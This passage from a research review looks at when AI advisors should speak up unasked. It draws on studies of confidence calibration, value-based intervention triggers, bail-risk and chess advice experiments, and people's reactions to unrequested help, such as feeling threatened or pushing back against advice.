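| Accuracy | 83.5% | 74.5% |
| Total harm | 435 | 315 |

The less accurate threshold does 28% less harm. If the problem were minor and a needless alert were three times as bad as a missed mistake, the higher threshold would be much better. The predictions are identical in both cases, so accuracy alone is not enough to choose the threshold.

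### When the stated probability is wrong

A threshold derived from consequences works only if predictions rated 90% likely are right about 90% of the time. Suppose a hospital considers a needless alert about some minor mistake four times as bad as missing one, which gives a threshold of 0.8. The software finds 100 orders that it rates as 90% likely to contain such a mistake and sends an alert for each. If the rating is accurate, the hospital gets 90 corrections and 10 needless alerts. Each needless alert offsets four corrections, so the net gain is equal to 50 corrections. If only 70% of the predictions are right, the hospital gets 70 corrections and 30 needless alerts, a net loss of 50, and would have done better to switch the alerts off.

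With a threshold of 0.25, the same miscalibration would do no harm in these cases, because the true figure of 70% is well above the threshold. Calibration errors matter when they put a case on the wrong side of the threshold, so designers should check calibration most carefully around the value they plan to use. The average error over all predictions can be small even when the predictions near 0.8 are badly off.

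The usual fix is to compare stated probabilities with what happened in past cases and correct the numbers. If events the software called 90% likely have happened 70% of the time, it should treat 90% as 70% and stay silent if that is below the threshold. But an advisor's own records are biased. Tang and colleagues point out that they show how people respond when it speaks, but may never show whether people needed help when it stayed silent.

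*PRISM* tested what happens without such a correction. Its cost-based threshold applies to the probability that the user will accept help:

p(accept) ≥ C / (C + p(need) × M),

where C is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing someone who needs help. If the two costs are equal and the user certainly needs help, the threshold is 0.5. If the probability of need is only 25%, it rises to 0.8. With uncalibrated probabilities, however, this rule did worse than simply speaking above 0.5. It scored 70.3 on F1, a measure that combines how many needed interventions a system makes with how many of its interventions are right, while the fixed cut-off scored 80.7. A version that used the costs but ignored need scored 46.8.

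F1 does not measure the costs that these rules try to reduce, so a lower F1 would not by itself count against them. Stronger evidence is that false alarms rose from 28% to 40% of interventions in the version that left out need. That version spoke much less often, and a more cautious system should be right more often when it does speak. *PRISM* attributes the rise to poor calibration, but if the confidence scores had merely been too high or too low, a stricter threshold would normally still have helped. The more confident predictions seem not to have been more reliable. The usual corrections cannot fix that, because they change the scores without changing how the cases are ranked.

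### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*Metacognitive sensitivity* is psychologists' term for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC is 0.5 when confidence carries no information about whether an answer is right, and 1 when it separates right and wrong answers perfectly.

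Either sensitivity or calibration can be perfect while the other is poor. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe the opposite case, someone who is 100% confident when right and 99% confident when wrong. This person's confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, even though the person is very overconfident.

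An advisor with a confidence threshold does much worse if it reports the same confidence in every case. Suppose two systems are each right in about 700 of 1,000 cases. The first always reports 70% confidence. The second reports 95% for 600 cases and 32.5% for the other 400, and both figures are accurate. With a threshold of 80%, the first system never speaks, while the second speaks 600 times and is right 570 times. Lowering the threshold to 60% doesn't help the first system, because it then speaks in all 1,000 cases and is wrong in 300.

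In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested whether this matters to people who receive advice. They showed 110 people short animations of coloured dots and asked which colour had the most dots. After answering, participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their own answer. Each person worked with one of five simulated assistants for 100 trials.

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
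|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The assistant that was right 55% of the time helped people more than three of the assistants that were right 66% of the time. People could use its confidence to decide when to follow it and when to trust themselves. This only works if people have useful judgment of their own. In Li and Steyvers' formal model, someone who is guessing should always follow the AI, so only the AI's accuracy matters.

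In the experiment, the AI gave advice on every trial, so people had to filter the advice themselves. A selective advisor would filter it for them by staying silent when its confidence is low, and it would need the same sensitivity. Participants also saw the correct answer after every trial, which gave them plenty of practice in reading the AI's confidence, whereas a physician may never learn whether an alert was right.

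### How far to trust a language model's confidence

An advisor built on a language model can prompt the model for a confidence estimate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates from 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. In one test, the models predicted the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current minimum age, and estimated the probability that the prediction was close enough. When the prediction had to be within one year, stated confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. When it only had to be within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. An advisor with this pattern would speak up too readily on hard decisions and too rarely on easy ones.

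On this test, the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for models that reason before answering and 0.48 for the others. More than nine times out of ten, the others stated a confidence that was a multiple of 5%, so for them a threshold of 81% would mostly work like one of 85%.

In a later test, newer models varied widely in how well their stated confidence matched the outcomes. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer unless they had been to a particular place. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester (0.105). Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score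 for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, did worst, at 0.367. Designers therefore can't assume that a threshold will work the same way after a model upgrade.

How well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones also depends on the subject. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, measured this for 33 models on exam questions. The average AUC was 0.75 for applied and professional subjects but about 0.66 for natural science and formal reasoning. Cacioli also compared successive models on questions that the older one had got wrong with high confidence. Claude Opus 4.5 was less confident than Opus 4.1 about the answers it still got wrong. Gemma 4 31B correctly answered most of the questions that Gemma 3 27B had confidently got wrong, but it was hardly less confident about the rest, and it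 was about 91% confident in its new mistakes. Gemma 4 would give better advice on average, but a confidence threshold would do little to catch its remaining mistakes.

As models improve, easy tests produce too few mistakes to show whether a model is less confident when it is wrong. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), the AUC, which measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, was 0.92 for GPT-5 and 0.64 for the smaller GPT-5 nano. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes on the 108 questions, so its AUC could not be calculated. A hospital would have to test such a model on harder cases to measure this.

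Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models the same answers to exam questions, either as the model's own reply or as something the user had written. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. If an advisor with this bias compared its own recommendation with a person's choice, it would overrate the recommendation and underrate the choice, so it would speak up too often. The researchers improved calibration without retraining by presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it before asking for a confidence rating. An advisor using this method would also judge both options in the same format.

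These studies all concern a model's confidence in its answers, mostly to exam and quiz questions. An advisor that speaks before the person has chosen also needs calibrated predictions of what that person will do, and there is less evidence about those. Li and colleagues report how often their network's predictions were right, but not whether actions it considered 90% likely happened 90% of the time.

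## When disagreement with the AI is a reason to speak

An advisor could predict people perfectly and still speak at the wrong moments, because "the person will act differently from the AI, so the AI should speak" skips several steps. The conclusion follows only if all of these are true:

1. The person is about to do something other than the recommended action.
2. The difference between the two actions matters to the result.
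3. The AI is right about which action is better.
4. The recommended action is still better if the person has to carry on alone afterwards.
5. "Better" means better by the person's own aims.

Li and colleagues' rule checks only whether the actions differ. That was reasonable for the bomb game, but each of the other assumptions can fail in a hospital, a courtroom or a chess game.

### Different actions with nearly the same value

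Two antibiotics may suit a patient about equally well. If the software slightly prefers one and the physician nearly always orders the other, a disagreement is almost certain and hardly matters. A better trigger is the *value gap*, the amount the person can expect to lose by deciding without the advice:

G(s) = Q(s, a*) − Σ P(a | s) Q(s, a).

As before, a* is the recommended action and P(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a without advice. The sum is the average result when the AI gives no advice.

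Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, spacing out the levofloxacin doses is worth 90, the daily dose 70 and a different antibiotic 88. A physician who chooses the daily dose 70% of the time, spaced doses 20% of the time and the other antibiotic 10% of the time averages 75.8, which leaves a value gap of 14.2 from the best option. In a second order, the software rates its own choice at 90 and the physician's favourite at 89, and the physician picks the favourite 95% of the time, so the gap is just under 1. With a confidence threshold of 80%, Li and colleagues' rule would trigger an alert for the second order but not the first, even though advice would help more in the first. If the burden of reading an alert is equivalent to losing 2 points, a rule based on the value gap would trigger an alert only for the first order, where the gap is larger than that burden.

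The value gap also improves on Torrey and Taylor's measure of importance, which is the best action's value minus the worst action's. By that measure, almost every prescription looks important, because the worst option is almost always a drug that could kill the patient. No physician would choose that drug, and the value gap gives such options almost no weight.

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, compared the two kinds of trigger. A teacher program monitors a student program that is learning to drive, and can take the controls from it. The teacher takes over under an action-based trigger when the student's likely actions differ too much from its own, and under a value-based trigger when its estimate of the value gap exceeds a set amount ε. In their example, the student is about to overtake a slow car, while a cautious teacher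 would stay behind it. Under the action-based trigger, the teacher takes over every time, so the student never gets past. The value-based trigger lets the student overtake as long as the teacher doesn't estimate that this is much worse than following.

Xue and colleagues also proved limits on how well the pair can do. Under the action-based trigger, their total reward stays within a band around what the teacher would earn alone, so a mediocre teacher holds back a good student. The value-based trigger has a floor but no such ceiling:

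reward of the pair ≥ reward of the teacher − (1 − β) ε / (1 − γ),

where β is a weighted measure of how often the teacher intervenes and γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. The floor is also tighter for long tasks. When γ is 0.99, 1/(1 − γ) is 100, while the matching term for the action-based trigger is its square, 10,000 (the other terms differ too, so the floors are not simply a hundred times apart).

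In a driving simulator, students with the value-based trigger eventually outperformed their medium and weak teachers, and the teacher soon had little reason to step in. With the action-based trigger, the teacher kept intervening and limited how well the students could do. But a student with the action-based trigger did best in one of three other control tasks. The students also had to accept help and could not get annoyed by it.

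*Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies a similar idea to people playing a restaurant kitchen game. It picks the tips that matter most for the score and compares them with a baseline that tries to match the player's actions to the optimal ones. According to *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, the later chess study, tips chosen by the expected difference from an optimal player improved performance.

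A value gap is harder to estimate than a disagreement is to detect, because the advisor has to know how good each action is, not only which is best. The estimate also tends to be too high, because an advisor that picks the action with the highest estimated value will often pick one it has overrated. Setting the threshold somewhat above the actual burden of a message would allow for this.

### The person may be right

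An advisor that is usually right can still be wrong in a large share of disagreements, because the easy cases, which the person also gets right, raise its accuracy but never produce a disagreement. Suppose there are two possible doses, the software picks the right one 90% of the time and the physician 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 22% of orders. In 13.5% of all orders the software is right and the physician is wrong, and in 8.5% the physician is right and the software is wrong, so the software is right in only 61% of disagreements. If its accuracy were 80%, it would be right in only 41% of them.

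The person's errors and the AI's are often not independent, because both may be looking at the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who has some private information and then sees the AI's advice. Suppose a physician has read the old blood test and examined the patient, and favours the daily dose. The software has only the blood test and advises against that dose. The physician has already taken the test into account, but may treat the software's advice as new evidence and so count the test twice. In the model, when the overlap in information is moderate and the AI is weak, its advice makes decisions worse and the system should withhold it. When the overlap is high, the AI should never advise the person, and one of them should decide alone.

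Noti and Chen used data from an earlier experiment on bail to measure how often advice can hurt. In the US, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and in some places software estimates the risk that the defendant will miss the court date or be arrested again. Participants in the experiment estimated this risk, saw an algorithm's estimate, and could then revise their own. Their first estimate was at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 66% of cases, and more accurate in 36%. In about a third of that 36%, seeing the algorithm's estimate made theirs worse.

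Noti and Chen then trained an advising policy to show the algorithm's estimate only when it was likely to be closer to the truth than the participant's. They trained it on 6,250 estimates that 250 people had made without help, along with what the defendants went on to do. For each new case, the policy uses the defendant's description and both estimates to decide whether to show the algorithm's.

They tested the policy on 1,096 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant estimated the risk for 50 real defendants, which gave 54,800 estimates in total. Noti and Chen assigned participants at random to one of five groups:

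| | Participants | Cases with advice | Advise-or-not choices correct | Quadratic score | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 258 | 0% | 52.5% | 0.719 | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| Random timing | 200 | 25% | 58.4% | 0.755 | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Constant advice | 220 | 100% | 42.0% | 0.770 | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| Learned policy | 218 | 37.0% | 74.1% | 0.781 | 22.9% | 51.4% |
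| Perfect timing | 200 | 39% | 100% | 0.825 | 19.6% | 37.5% |

Advising is correct here if the algorithm's estimate was closer to the outcome than the participant's, and staying silent is correct otherwise. The quadratic score is 1 minus the squared error. Someone who estimates a 40% risk for a defendant who then keeps to the terms has an error of 0.4 and scores 0.84.

The learned policy beat constant advice while sending just over a third as many messages. The improvement was statistically significant but small, at 0.011 points, compared with 0.051 for constant advice over no advice. Random timing did worse than constant advice, so timing mattered. Still, about a third of the learned policy's messages went to people whose own estimate was at least as good as the algorithm's, and it stayed silent in about a third of the cases where the algorithm's estimate was better.

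The scores are also less impressive next to a simple benchmark. Noti and Chen report that 32.6% of defendants broke the terms. At that rate, someone who ignored the descriptions and answered 30% every time would score about 0.78, as much as the learned-policy group. The algorithm alone scored 0.801. The learned-policy group did better than the algorithm on the linear score, which is 1 minus the error, but that measure rewards extreme answers. Someone who answered 0% for every defendant would have had a higher linear score than all five groups.

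Perfect timing used the defendants' actual outcomes, so no working system could copy it. It also revealed those outcomes. If a participant answers 30% and the system indicates that 50% is closer to the truth, the defendant must have broken the terms, because the truth is either 0 or 100%. A participant who worked this out could have answered 100%.

Compared with constant advice, the learned policy led to fewer errors overall but more false negatives. Noti and Chen counted an estimate above 30% as calling the defendant high-risk. A false positive is a defendant who was called high-risk but kept to the terms, and a false negative is one who was not called high-risk but broke them. The learned policy reduced false positives from 38.0% to 22.9% and increased false negatives from 41.8% to 51.4%. For 1,000 defendants, that is about 102 fewer people wrongly called high-risk and 31 more violators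 missed. If missing a violator is more than about 3.3 times as bad as wrongly calling someone high-risk, constant advice gave the better result. Participants were better at telling the two kinds of defendant apart under the learned policy (d′, a signal-detection measure of this ability, rose from about 0.5 to 0.7), but they were also more reluctant to call anyone high-risk.

False positives fell from 45.6% to 31.9% for black defendants and from 29.7% to 13.2% for white defendants. Participants in every group, including the groups without advice, still rated black defendants more harshly. By Noti and Chen's overall measure, the algorithm had the largest disparity of all, even though race was not one of its inputs.

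### Rarer advice and independent judgment

When their estimate differed from the algorithm's, participants who received constant advice adopted the algorithm's exact number only 30.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for those with the learned policy. Part of the difference could come from the wording, because participants with the learned policy were told that their estimate was likely to have a high error, which is a stronger nudge than a number alone. But the random-timing group saw a neutral message and still adopted the number 68.3% of the time.

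Within the random-timing group, people who received less advice followed it more (a correlation of −0.23). Noti and Chen call this the *scarcity effect* and suggest that people get used to frequent advice and value rare advice more. However, the amount of advice depended partly on participants' own answers, because the system sent nothing when a participant's estimate already matched the algorithm's. Participants who had learned to answer like the algorithm therefore received fewer messages, and they may have been the ones who trusted it most.

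Scarce advice may affect people differently depending on how they rate their own skills. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people a series of personal finance decisions. For one group, the AI withheld advice on two of the first six decisions, chosen at random. Everyone received advice on the last two. Among people who rated their own financial skills highest, those with the selective AI accepted this later advice 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those with constant advice. Among the rest, acceptance was 68.1% with the selective AI and 73.4% with constant advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the AI withheld advice at random, better advice does not explain the higher acceptance among people who rated their skills highest.

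In Noti and Chen's experiment, constant advice also seemed to make people imitate the algorithm, even where their own judgment was good. The algorithm never gave a risk of zero. People without advice did so in 10.5% of cases, and these estimates were more accurate than their average. People who received constant advice almost stopped giving zeros (2.2% of first estimates), although they made their first estimate before seeing the algorithm's. With the learned policy, people kept giving them (11.0%). This matters for any advisor that uses disagreement as a signal, because people who imitate the algorithm disagree with it less but do not necessarily make fewer mistakes.

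Well-timed advice may also have taught people something. In the learned-policy group, first estimates were at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 62.5% of cases, compared with 58.0% under constant advice and 52.5% with no advice. This share rose over the 50 cases only with the learned policy and with perfect timing, and the learned policy gave less advice as the share rose. The improvement was much weaker when measured against what the defendants actually did, so participants may mostly have learned to predict the algorithm's estimates.

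The participants were lay people who read a description with seven facts about the defendant, spent about 20 minutes on the whole task and could earn a bonus of up to $3. A judge has more experience, may hear things in court that are not in the data, and has to answer for the decision. That extra information should make judges right in more of their disagreements with the algorithm, and an advising policy trained on lay people's estimates would not reflect that. The experiment is good evidence that a system can learn from past decisions when to speak, but the policy would have to be trained on judges' decisions before anyone used it in court.

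### Will the person do better with the advice?

Noti and Chen's policy estimates who is more accurate. That is not quite the same as estimating whether advice will help, because people may ignore good advice or combine it badly with their own view. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, therefore compare the person's expected error in a case without the advice, r₀(x), and with it, r₁(x). The difference is the value of the information:

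VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x).

They prove that the best rule is to show the advice when this difference is above a threshold. The threshold is zero if the number of messages is unlimited, and it rises under a tight limit so that the system uses its messages where they help most. Nobody can observe the same person making the same decision both with and without advice, so the system learns from different people who faced the same cases.

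One of their tests used 1,000 emails that people had to classify as legitimate or fraudulent. People were right about 79% of the time without help, but only 76% of the time when they always saw a model's answer. Accuracy was about 81% when they saw advice on at most 30% of the emails, chosen by estimated value of information. A rule that showed advice on the most uncertain emails never did better than no advice. An email that is hard for the person can also be hard for the model, and then the model's answer is of little use.

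Those figures combine decisions that people had already made under each condition. Giacchetta and colleagues also ran two live studies with a total of 545 people, comparing their rule with letting people choose when to see the advice. When people classified noisy images, accuracy was higher with the rule (80% against 77%). For emails, there was no clear difference (82% against 83%), perhaps because people followed the model's answer less often when the system had shown it unasked (85% against 96%). *The Value of AI Advice* accounts for this kind of response by having the advisor estimate, when deciding whether to speak, how likely the person is to accept a recommendation that contradicts their own judgment.

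### Good moves that the person cannot follow up

So far, "better" has meant better according to the AI's estimates, which usually assume that someone as strong as the AI will make the remaining decisions. Suppose a chess player has two candidate moves, and count a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The average results are:

| | With expert follow-up | With the player's own follow-up |
|---|---|---|
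| Move A | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Move B | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A chess engine can be right about a position and still give advice that is bad for a particular player. Suppose a player is about to choose move B, while move A starts a sacrifice that wins by force, but only if the player finds six difficult moves in a row. The engine rates A 0.2 higher than B, so an advisor that relies on it speaks up and recommends A. If the player listens and then has to continue alone, their expected result falls from 0.7 to 0.4.

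*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* corrects for this by replacing the expert's values with the person's own. The gain from stepping in with move a is

Δ(s, a) = Qᴴ(s, a) − Vᴴ(s),

where Qᴴ(s, a) is the expected result if the player continues alone after move a, and Vᴴ(s) is the expected result without any intervention. This has the same form as the value gap, but it gives B the higher value. An assistant with a single intervention should save it for the position where Δ is largest. This is easy to find when the game is over. During play, the assistant has to decide whether to use its only chance now or wait for a better one.

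To estimate these values, the researchers trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to imitate players of different ratings. They then took 100,000 positions at each of five ratings, changed one move and let the model play out the rest. At every rating, moves chosen using the player's own values did better than those of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. The advantage in win rate was over 2 percentage points for weak players (rated 800) and about 0.3 points for strong players (rated 2400), because strong players can follow up most of the engine's moves.

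The advantage also shrinks as the assistant steps in more often, because the method assumes that the player will continue alone. Suppose the assistant will guide the player through the rest of the game with probability q. In the table above, move A is then worth 0.4 + 0.6q and move B 0.7 + 0.1q, so A is better once q is above 60%. In simulated games, choosing by the player's own values beat the engine for 800-rated players as long as the assistant made no more than about half the moves. For 2400-rated players, it was better only up to about 5% of moves.

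The simulations may favour the method, because the same model of human play chose the moves and played out the games. The researchers therefore tested the method by having 20 people play 600 games against the model. They selected positions where they expected the method to beat both the engine's move and the player's usual move by at least 20 points. It clearly did for players rated under 2000, and the difference was over 35 points for the weakest players. It did no better than the engine for the strongest players. The model had predicted a similar advantage at every level, so it seems to have overestimated how well weak players can follow up an engine move and underestimated how well strong players can.

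These positions were hand-picked, so we can infer little about an average game from the large differences. The players also couldn't refuse a recommendation, because each game started just after the recommended move.

*Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) describes the same problem in Pac-Man. People often play by reacting to the nearest danger, while a program may recommend a move that only makes sense as part of a longer plan. In the paper's experiments with software students, six teachers each gave advice on every fourth move. The best player among the teachers averaged 3,634 points on its own, while the two most helpful teachers averaged only 2,608 and 2,493. Those two also had the scores that varied least relative to their average, which suggests that occasional advice should work well whatever the student does next. Among 30 teachers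 trained in the same way, however, the link between steady scores and good teaching was modest (a correlation of −0.3).

Another solution is to change how the AI plays. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) trains chess programs to play strongly, but in a way that lets a much weaker player take over at any point and still do well. An advisor built on a program like this could recommend its own moves with less risk of leaving the player in a position they can't handle.

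Advice that suits a player's present skill has a drawback for someone who wants to improve, because a player who only hears about move B will not learn to handle the positions that follow A. A coach might sensibly recommend A in a practice game and B in a tournament. The chess study measures the result of the current game and leaves the effect on learning to future work.

### When the two want different things

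All of these tests assume that the AI and the person agree on what counts as a good result. Suppose a navigation system recommends the motorway, which takes 30 minutes, but every day a driver takes the coast road, which takes 36. If the system measures value in minutes, the coast road is six minutes worse each day. That estimate is correct, and the driver could easily follow the recommended route. But if the driver thinks the view is worth the extra six minutes, taking the coast road is not a mistake.

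The driver's choices alone don't show whether the driver doesn't know about the motorway or prefers the coast, because both would produce the same record. A system that assumes people always choose what they want would never find a mistake, while one that assumes everyone wants to save time would count the coast road as a mistake every morning. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers what they want from their orders can do better than one that follows the orders literally. But the robot does worse when its model leaves out something the person cares about, as the navigation system leaves out the view.

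The earlier examples have the same ambiguity. The student driver who overtakes may be a poor judge of risk, or may care more than the teacher does about arriving early. Two judges could agree that a defendant has a 30% chance of breaking the terms, but one may worry more about jailing people needlessly and the other about new crimes. More accurate risk estimates would not stop them from deciding differently.

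An advisor can learn more from what people do after they have the relevant facts. If the driver switches to the motorway after one message about the travel times, they probably didn't know about it. If they have seen both times and still take the coast road, they more likely prefer that route, and the system has little reason to mention the motorway again unless something changes, such as a closure on the coast road.

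## How people react to advice they did not ask for

If a navigation system suggests the motorway every morning to a driver who plans to take the coast road, the driver needs about two seconds to read the message. The message may also interrupt a conversation, make the driver wonder whether the coast road is blocked, annoy them, imply that they can't plan a route, or make them more determined to take the coast road. Annoyance is only one of these effects, and researchers measure them in different ways.

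| Cost | What happens | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | The person stops their task and has to find their place again | Extra time and errors on the task; *resumption lag*, the time from the end of the interruption to the return to work |
| Weighing a contradiction | The person compares the advice with their own plan | Seconds between the advice and the response; ratings of difficulty |
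| Irritation | The person finds the advice a nuisance | Ratings of annoyance or satisfaction; how often people dismiss messages |
| Threat to competence | The person takes the advice as a sign that they seem incapable | Agreement with statements about doubting one's own ability |
| *Reactance* | The person feels pushed and resists | Whether people move away from the advised option; reports of anger and counterarguments |

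A message can be quick to read and still be insulting, so a study that only times people will miss part of the cost.

### Interruptions at different moments

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave 50 people typical computer tasks and interrupted them with the same side tasks either between two main tasks or in the middle of one. Interruptions between tasks hurt performance less, probably because people have attention to spare when they have just finished something. Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?*, timed interruptions by how hard people were likely to be thinking, and found that the timing also affected people's mood and how favourably they judged the interruption.

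The timing of an interruption within a task also matters. *Investigating Episodes of Mobile Phone Activity* describes an experiment in which people programming a video recorder got back to work fastest when they were interrupted just before a new stage. *Measuring the after-effects of disruption on task performance* (2017) reports that the size of the effect of interruptions lasting 30 seconds to two minutes differed between reading, visual search and monitoring.

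Unlike a side task, advice concerns the work the person is already doing. That may make it easier to take in, but it also limits when it is useful. An alert about a patient's order would disrupt a physician least between patients, but by then the order has gone to the pharmacy.

### Feeling judged

Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 working adults to imagine preparing a client presentation with some help. The helper was either a colleague or ChatGPT, and helped either on request or unasked. Participants rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence."

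Unrequested help raised the average threat score from 1.83 to 2.83 when it came from a colleague, but only from 2.37 to 2.70 when it came from ChatGPT. The increase for ChatGPT accounts for less than 1% of the variation in scores. It was smaller mainly because people already found asking ChatGPT for help more threatening than asking a colleague.

In a second experiment with 571 people, an AI add-on for PowerPoint either waited for a request, offered help and asked whether to proceed, or delivered a finished draft unasked. The threat scores were 2.47, 2.93 and 2.84, so asking first did not reduce the threat compared with delivering the draft unasked. This is a problem for Horvitz's middle option of asking before acting. However, the assistant that asked first still needed the user to upload the data, while the other had already done the work, which may have offset the threat of acting without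 permission.

*When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive* (Diebel, Goutier and colleagues, 2024) found a larger effect. The study asked 92 people to imagine writing code with an AI agent. Either the user asked the agent to take over, or the agent remarked that the user was taking longer than usual and offered to take over. On seven-point scales, the unrequested offer lowered satisfaction from 4.23 to 3.14 and raised the feeling of lost competence from 3.45 to 4.21. This is a harsh test of advice, because the agent criticised the user's speed and would have finished the code without letting the user review it. Feeling less competent explains only a small part of the damage. The effect of unrequested help on people's intention to use the agent fell only from 1.64 to 1.41 points after accounting for that feeling. People may simply have disliked an agent that offered to take over their job.

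*The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents* (Adam, Diebel and Goutier, 2023) reports an experiment with 199 software developers, who felt threatened by help the agent started only if the agent was more competent than they were. *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks* (Goutier, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) reports a stronger effect when the task mattered to people's sense of who they are. People may therefore find unrequested help hardest to accept from the most competent advisors.

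### Choosing the opposite

The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the term reactance in the 1960s for the urge to win back a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, tested whether advice can provoke it. They showed students four recipes for a granola bar, with scores for taste and calories. Recipe C tasted better than recipe B and had fewer calories, so there was no good reason to prefer B. Before choosing, the students read that a health magazine strongly recommended for or against one of the recipes. Two later experiments used the same bars, and a fourth used cars and a car magazine.

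The table shows how many students chose the attractive option (recipe C or the best car) after a recommendation for or against it.

| | Magazine recommended it | Magazine recommended against it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 71% | 93% |
| Experiment 2, students who might receive the bar they chose | 65% | 95% |
| Experiment 2, students who might receive a random bar | 75% | 44% |
| Experiment 3, students prone to reactance | 53% | 79% |
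| Experiment 3, other students | 63% | 36% |
| Experiment 4 (cars), students prone to reactance | 47% | 92% |
| Experiment 4 (cars), other students | 53% | 52% |

In the first experiment, recipe C was more popular when the magazine warned against it than when the magazine praised it. The same advice from a shopper at a taste test had no clear effect, so the students were not just ignoring a source they distrusted. The second experiment suggests that people resist advice when they have a real choice to defend. Students who rejected the warning in that experiment were also very confident (9.5 out of 10, compared with an average of 7.3 in the other groups), although they found the decision harder and less satisfying.

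In the third experiment, a questionnaire measured how easily each student feels pushed around. Students who scored high went against the magazine's advice and the others followed it. The two effects cancelled out, so about 58% of students overall chose recipe C whether the magazine praised it or warned against it. A company that tested its advisor by comparing averages would wrongly conclude that the advice had no effect.

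Reactance makes people take the recommended action less often than they would have without advice. If a physician would space out doses 20% of the time without an alert to do so and 10% with one, the alert does harm even when its advice is right.

These experiments have several limits. Fitzsimons and Lehmann inferred what students preferred from earlier tests instead of asking them, and each group in the first experiment had only about 16 students. Every group received a recommendation, so it is hard to say how far each kind of advice moved people. Nobody asked for advice, so the experiments don't show that requested advice would have been received better. The students had also all seen the options before they got the advice, and Fitzsimons and Lehmann warn that advice may feel less like an intrusion when it arrives before people have a preference. If so, an advisor that waits until the person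 has made a draft choice avoids needless messages but runs a higher risk of reactance.

*Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025) tested reactance theory's account of how people come to resist advice. In data from 955 participants, that account fitted better than the alternatives. *The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes* compared requested with unrequested advice between people, using a survey of real conversations and a set of imagined ones. People rated unrequested advice as less useful and were less likely to follow it, but this depended on whether they had wanted advice. Someone can want advice without asking for it, and an advisor that speaks unasked is assuming that they do.

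### Three trials with programmers

People who imagine a scene can't find out whether the help is any good. Three studies of programmers gave them working assistants.

In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had 65 students write Python for 40 minutes, half the time with an ordinary chat assistant and half with one that also made unrequested suggestions. The second assistant waited until the student had paused for five seconds and left at least 20 seconds between rounds of suggestions. It responded immediately if the student ran code that produced an error. Each suggestion appeared as a one-line summary that the student could open or ignore. Each student was randomly assigned this version, one that could also preview its changes in the code, or a more persistent one that waited only five seconds between rounds and showed five suggestions instead of three.

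| Version | Gain in tests passed, compared with ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 18.0% | 90% |
| Suggestions with preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent suggestions | 11.6% | 47% |

The gains are too uncertain to rank the three versions, but students clearly preferred some to others. Their code passed more tests with the persistent version than with ordinary chat, so an employer who looked only at output would see little wrong with it. Yet students called it distracting and annoying.

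The proactive assistant could see the student's code and the ordinary chat assistant could not, so some of the benefit, and some of the preference, may come from not having to paste code into a chat window. A fairer comparison would give both assistants the same access.

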